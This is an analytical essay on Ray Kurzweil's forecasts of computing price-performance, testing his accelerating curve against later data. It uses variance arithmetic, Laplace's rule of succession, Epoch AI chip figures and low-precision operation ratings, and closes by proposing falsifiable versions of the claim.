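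The analogy explains why a trend can be steady even though nobody directs it. How steady depends on the number of projects and on how far their fortunes are linked. Suppose that N projects each have an uncertain result with spread σ, and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The spread of their average is

σ × √(1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N))

A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, which move almost independently, so random variation in their average is negligible. With 10,000 independent research projects, the spread of their average would be 1 per cent of σ, the spread for a single project. With a correlation of 0.1 between projects, it would be 32 per cent, and adding more projects would hardly reduce it. Chip projects depend on the same factories, customers and physical limits, so a common obstacle can slow many of them at once.

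Gases also change their behaviour abruptly. Steam cooled from 200 to 100 degrees Celsius at ordinary pressure shrinks smoothly by about a fifth. If it loses more heat at that point, it condenses into water and takes up about 1/1,600 of the volume. Physicists can explain this from the forces between molecules, but they could not have predicted it by extending the smooth part of the curve. Similarly, a regular fall in prices while transistors were shrinking does not show what will happen to prices when transistors stop shrinking. Kurzweil's analogy supports a steady trend within a paradigm better than it supports an orderly change to the next one.

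His remaining defence is that he published his curves in advance. In a 2024 talk he said he had found the trend 45 years earlier and believed it would continue. This is a strong reply on prices, because the 2001 essay contains an explicit formula that anyone can check against later machines. It does not help with the sequence of paradigms, because all four transitions had happened before he numbered them. He fitted the sequence to those four and predicted only the fifth.

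### What four successes are worth

The blogger who reprinted the exchange with Allen summed up Kurzweil's attitude as a belief that all future problems will be solved because past ones were, but allowed that this might be unfair. Past successes are some evidence of future ones, and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate of how much.

Suppose that every succession has the same unknown probability p of working, and that before seeing any evidence every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n successes and no failures, high values of p have become more likely. Averaging over all of them gives the probability that the next succession will work:

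(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Kurzweil's four past transitions give a probability of 5/6 for one more success. Sorting computers by switching device leaves only two transitions and gives 3/4. Nordhaus's seven stages contain six transitions and give 7/8. The probability of k further successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), where n is the number of past transitions.

| Past transitions counted | Next one works | Next two work | Next five work |
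|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 83% | 71% | 50% |
| 6 | 88% | 78% | 58% |

The boundaries therefore affect the result, but not enough to make the next transition doubtful. Forecasts that depend on several more transitions are much less certain, and Kurzweil's 2001 projections ran to the end of the century.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. Kurzweil's argument requires new paradigms to arrive early enough to keep price-performance on its trend. Nordhaus found no clear trend before 1945, so a critic might not count the move to relays as a success. With three successes in four attempts, the general form of Laplace's rule, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), gives a 67 per cent chance that the next attempt succeeds.

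Laplace's rule also assumes independent cases that nobody selected for their success. If 100 technologies each had an even chance of finding a successor whenever they needed one, about six would succeed four times in a row by luck. A writer looking for long-running trends would notice those six, and the rule would give each an 83 per cent chance of succeeding again, although the true chance would still be 50 per cent. Computing attracted Kurzweil's attention because it had improved for so long, and less successful technologies suggest that such selection matters.

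The transitions were not independent either. Tubes, transistors and chips all drew on the same growing electronics industry, and transistors and chips both improved by getting smaller, which a successor may not be able to do. The 5/6 estimate is best treated as a rough starting point, to be raised or lowered based on evidence about the actual candidates to succeed chips.

### Four versions of the claim

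Whether Kurzweil's claim can fail depends on which version of it he is defending.

| Version | What would refute it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular computing takes over by about 2020 | Flat silicon logic still dominates after that date | Refuted |
| Doubling times keep getting shorter | Over a decade or more, doubling times stay level or lengthen | Refuted at the rate Kurzweil forecast |
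| Price-performance grows at a steady exponential rate | Growth stays far below a stated rate for a decade or more | Holds for AI chips, but ordinary processors have slowed |
| Some successor will arrive, at no stated date | Nothing | Untestable |

The first two versions are the most interesting scientifically, because Kurzweil risked being wrong when he stated them. Defending the third or fourth version does not answer objections to the first two.

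### Testing the accelerating curve

The formula in the 2001 essay unambiguously gives a rise in price-performance of about 475,000-fold between 2005 and 2024. But in the introduction to his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, adjusted for inflation, as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. That would be a doubling every 17 months over the 19 years.

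The 11,200-fold gain probably took 18 years rather than 19, because the book's chart ends in 2023 and Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. His 2001 formula predicts a gain of about 221,000-fold from 2005 to 2023, so by his own figures computing gained only about a twentieth as much as he had forecast. The level reached in 2023 was only about a hundredth of the forecast level, which implies that the best machine of 2005 was already at about a fifth of the level the formula gives for that year.

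Under the formula, the doubling time should also have shortened, from 13.6 months in 2005 to 10.8 months in 2024. The 2024 book's figure of sixteen months is longer than either. Random variation may explain part of the gap, but the accelerating curve would still have been no better a guide than a slower, steady one.

Kurzweil's simpler forecasts from the same period were also too high. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology was doubling in power every year, which would have meant a 262,000-fold gain over those 18 years. He also expected a billion-fold gain in 25 years, which requires doubling every ten months.

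He repeated the billion-fold forecast in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), noting that computing had already improved by that factor since he was a student in the late 1960s. That past gain works out to a doubling about every 17 months over some four decades. At that pace, the next 25 years would bring only about a 200,000-fold gain.

Kurzweil nevertheless writes in his 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He describes the price-performance trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards. He can reasonably revise his description to fit new data, but he cannot then claim that the revised version passed a test that the original failed.

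An independent estimate gives a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 116 per cent a year for the same period.

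Three years is a short test, and performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch also averages over everything sold, while Kurzweil tracks the best value available. But a longer comparison in Epoch's data gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which reached customers in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 at its launch in 2016. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, while the 2001 formula gives a gain of about 770-fold for the same period.

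Some defenders still expect prices to return to the accelerating curve. The 2023 LessWrong post plots a new graphics card and describes it as essentially on trend, although the card's price-performance was more than a hundred times below Kurzweil's formula. A gap that size is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart covering more than a century. The post does make a claim that could fail. Its forecast for 2030 is a gain of roughly 1,000-fold if growth is accelerating and tenfold if it is only exponential. Growth at the rate Epoch measured would produce a gain of about 16-fold over those seven years.

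### Low-precision arithmetic and benchmark prices

There may still have been a milder acceleration. If we take the total gain since 1939 that Kurzweil gave in his 2024 talk and remove the gain since 2005, the average doubling time for the earlier period is about 19 months. A doubling time of 16 months since 2005 would then be a modest improvement, but it may come from a change in what engineers count as a calculation.

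A chip can perform more operations per second if it works with shorter numbers. An eight-bit number can take 256 values, while a 32-bit number can take more than four billion. A commenter on the LessWrong post lists about 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second for Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, and 661 trillion for eight-bit operations on its specialized matrix circuits. The choice between these ratings changes the card's price-performance by a factor of eight, or three doublings.

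The last machine in Kurzweil's 2024 table, Google's TPU v5e, is rated at 393 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Its price is also uncertain because Google did not sell the chip, and the estimates in the post range from $3,000 to $6,000.

Epoch corrects for precision by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If Kurzweil's machine for 2005 was rated on 32-bit numbers, the same correction would reduce his 11,200-fold gain to 2,800-fold, a doubling every 19 months, and the apparent acceleration since 2005 would disappear.

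Whether to make this correction depends on how the computer is used. Neural networks often work well with eight-bit numbers, so a buyer who runs them gets the full benefit of the cheaper arithmetic, while a scientist whose simulation needs 64-bit numbers gets none. Kurzweil can also point out that he announced in 2001 he would count a cheaper, neural kind of calculation, so he did not introduce the idea to save his forecast. But the gain from shorter numbers is limited, because engineers cannot go below one bit.

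A more radical alternative is to track the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test questions. That price falls when hardware gets cheaper and when researchers find ways to get the same answers with fewer calculations. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as many calculations and the number needed falls to a third. The price of the score then falls 4.5-fold a year, though hardware accounts for only 1.5-fold of that.

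Kurzweil's 2005 appendix blurs this distinction. It defines computing power as calculations per second per unit of cost, but lists the fast Fourier transform, a method for finding the frequencies in a signal, among the innovations that increase it. For a million data points, this method needs roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a reduction by a factor of about 50,000. The computer still performs no more calculations per second than before.

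For someone who wants to use AI, the price of reaching a given benchmark score may well be the more useful figure. But it cannot be used to defend the 2001 curve, which was a forecast of calculations per second. Switching to it now because it falls faster would mean choosing the measure after seeing the result. The historical record does not support extrapolating this price either, because early machines such as census tabulators cannot be scored on the benchmarks. A forecast in the new measure would need its own data and test.

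### Making the weaker versions testable

The steady exponential has held up much better than the accelerating one. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, which means doubling about every 20 months. Kurzweil's recent estimate of the doubling time is 16 months, and Epoch's is 20. The three estimates use different machines and measures, so their agreement is encouraging. But Coyle and Hampton found that improvement in ordinary processors has slowed since the mid-2010s, which is a reason for caution.

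However, almost all the improvement in logic since 2005 came from silicon transistors in a single layer. A steady trend in this period therefore shows how far engineers could extend the fifth paradigm, not that a sixth replaced it.

A defender could make the steady version testable by fixing the rate, the measure and the margin of error now. A doubling every 18 months from 2023 would bring a hundredfold gain by 2033. For transistor prices, Farmer and Lafond's method gives a margin of error of about a factor of ten over ten years. With the same margin, a gain of less than tenfold by 2033 would count heavily against the claim. Without a stated rate, the defender could accept a doubling every three years, then every six, and still call the growth exponential.

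Kurzweil has made his claim harder to test. Letters from Prometheus notes that the 2024 book, unlike its predecessor, makes no numerical predictions about price-performance. The book's introduction says that "new technologies" will succeed transistors, but it doesn't name one or give a date, so evidence could confirm the statement but never refute it.

Kurzweil's claim would become a real forecast if he said, for example, that by 2040 most new logic chips will either have at least four layers of transistors or use switches not made of silicon, and that price-performance will have doubled at least every two years since 2023. The second condition requires a gain of about 360-fold. If the new chips arrived but the gain were only tenfold, flat silicon would have a successor, but the trend Kurzweil expected it to sustain would have ended.
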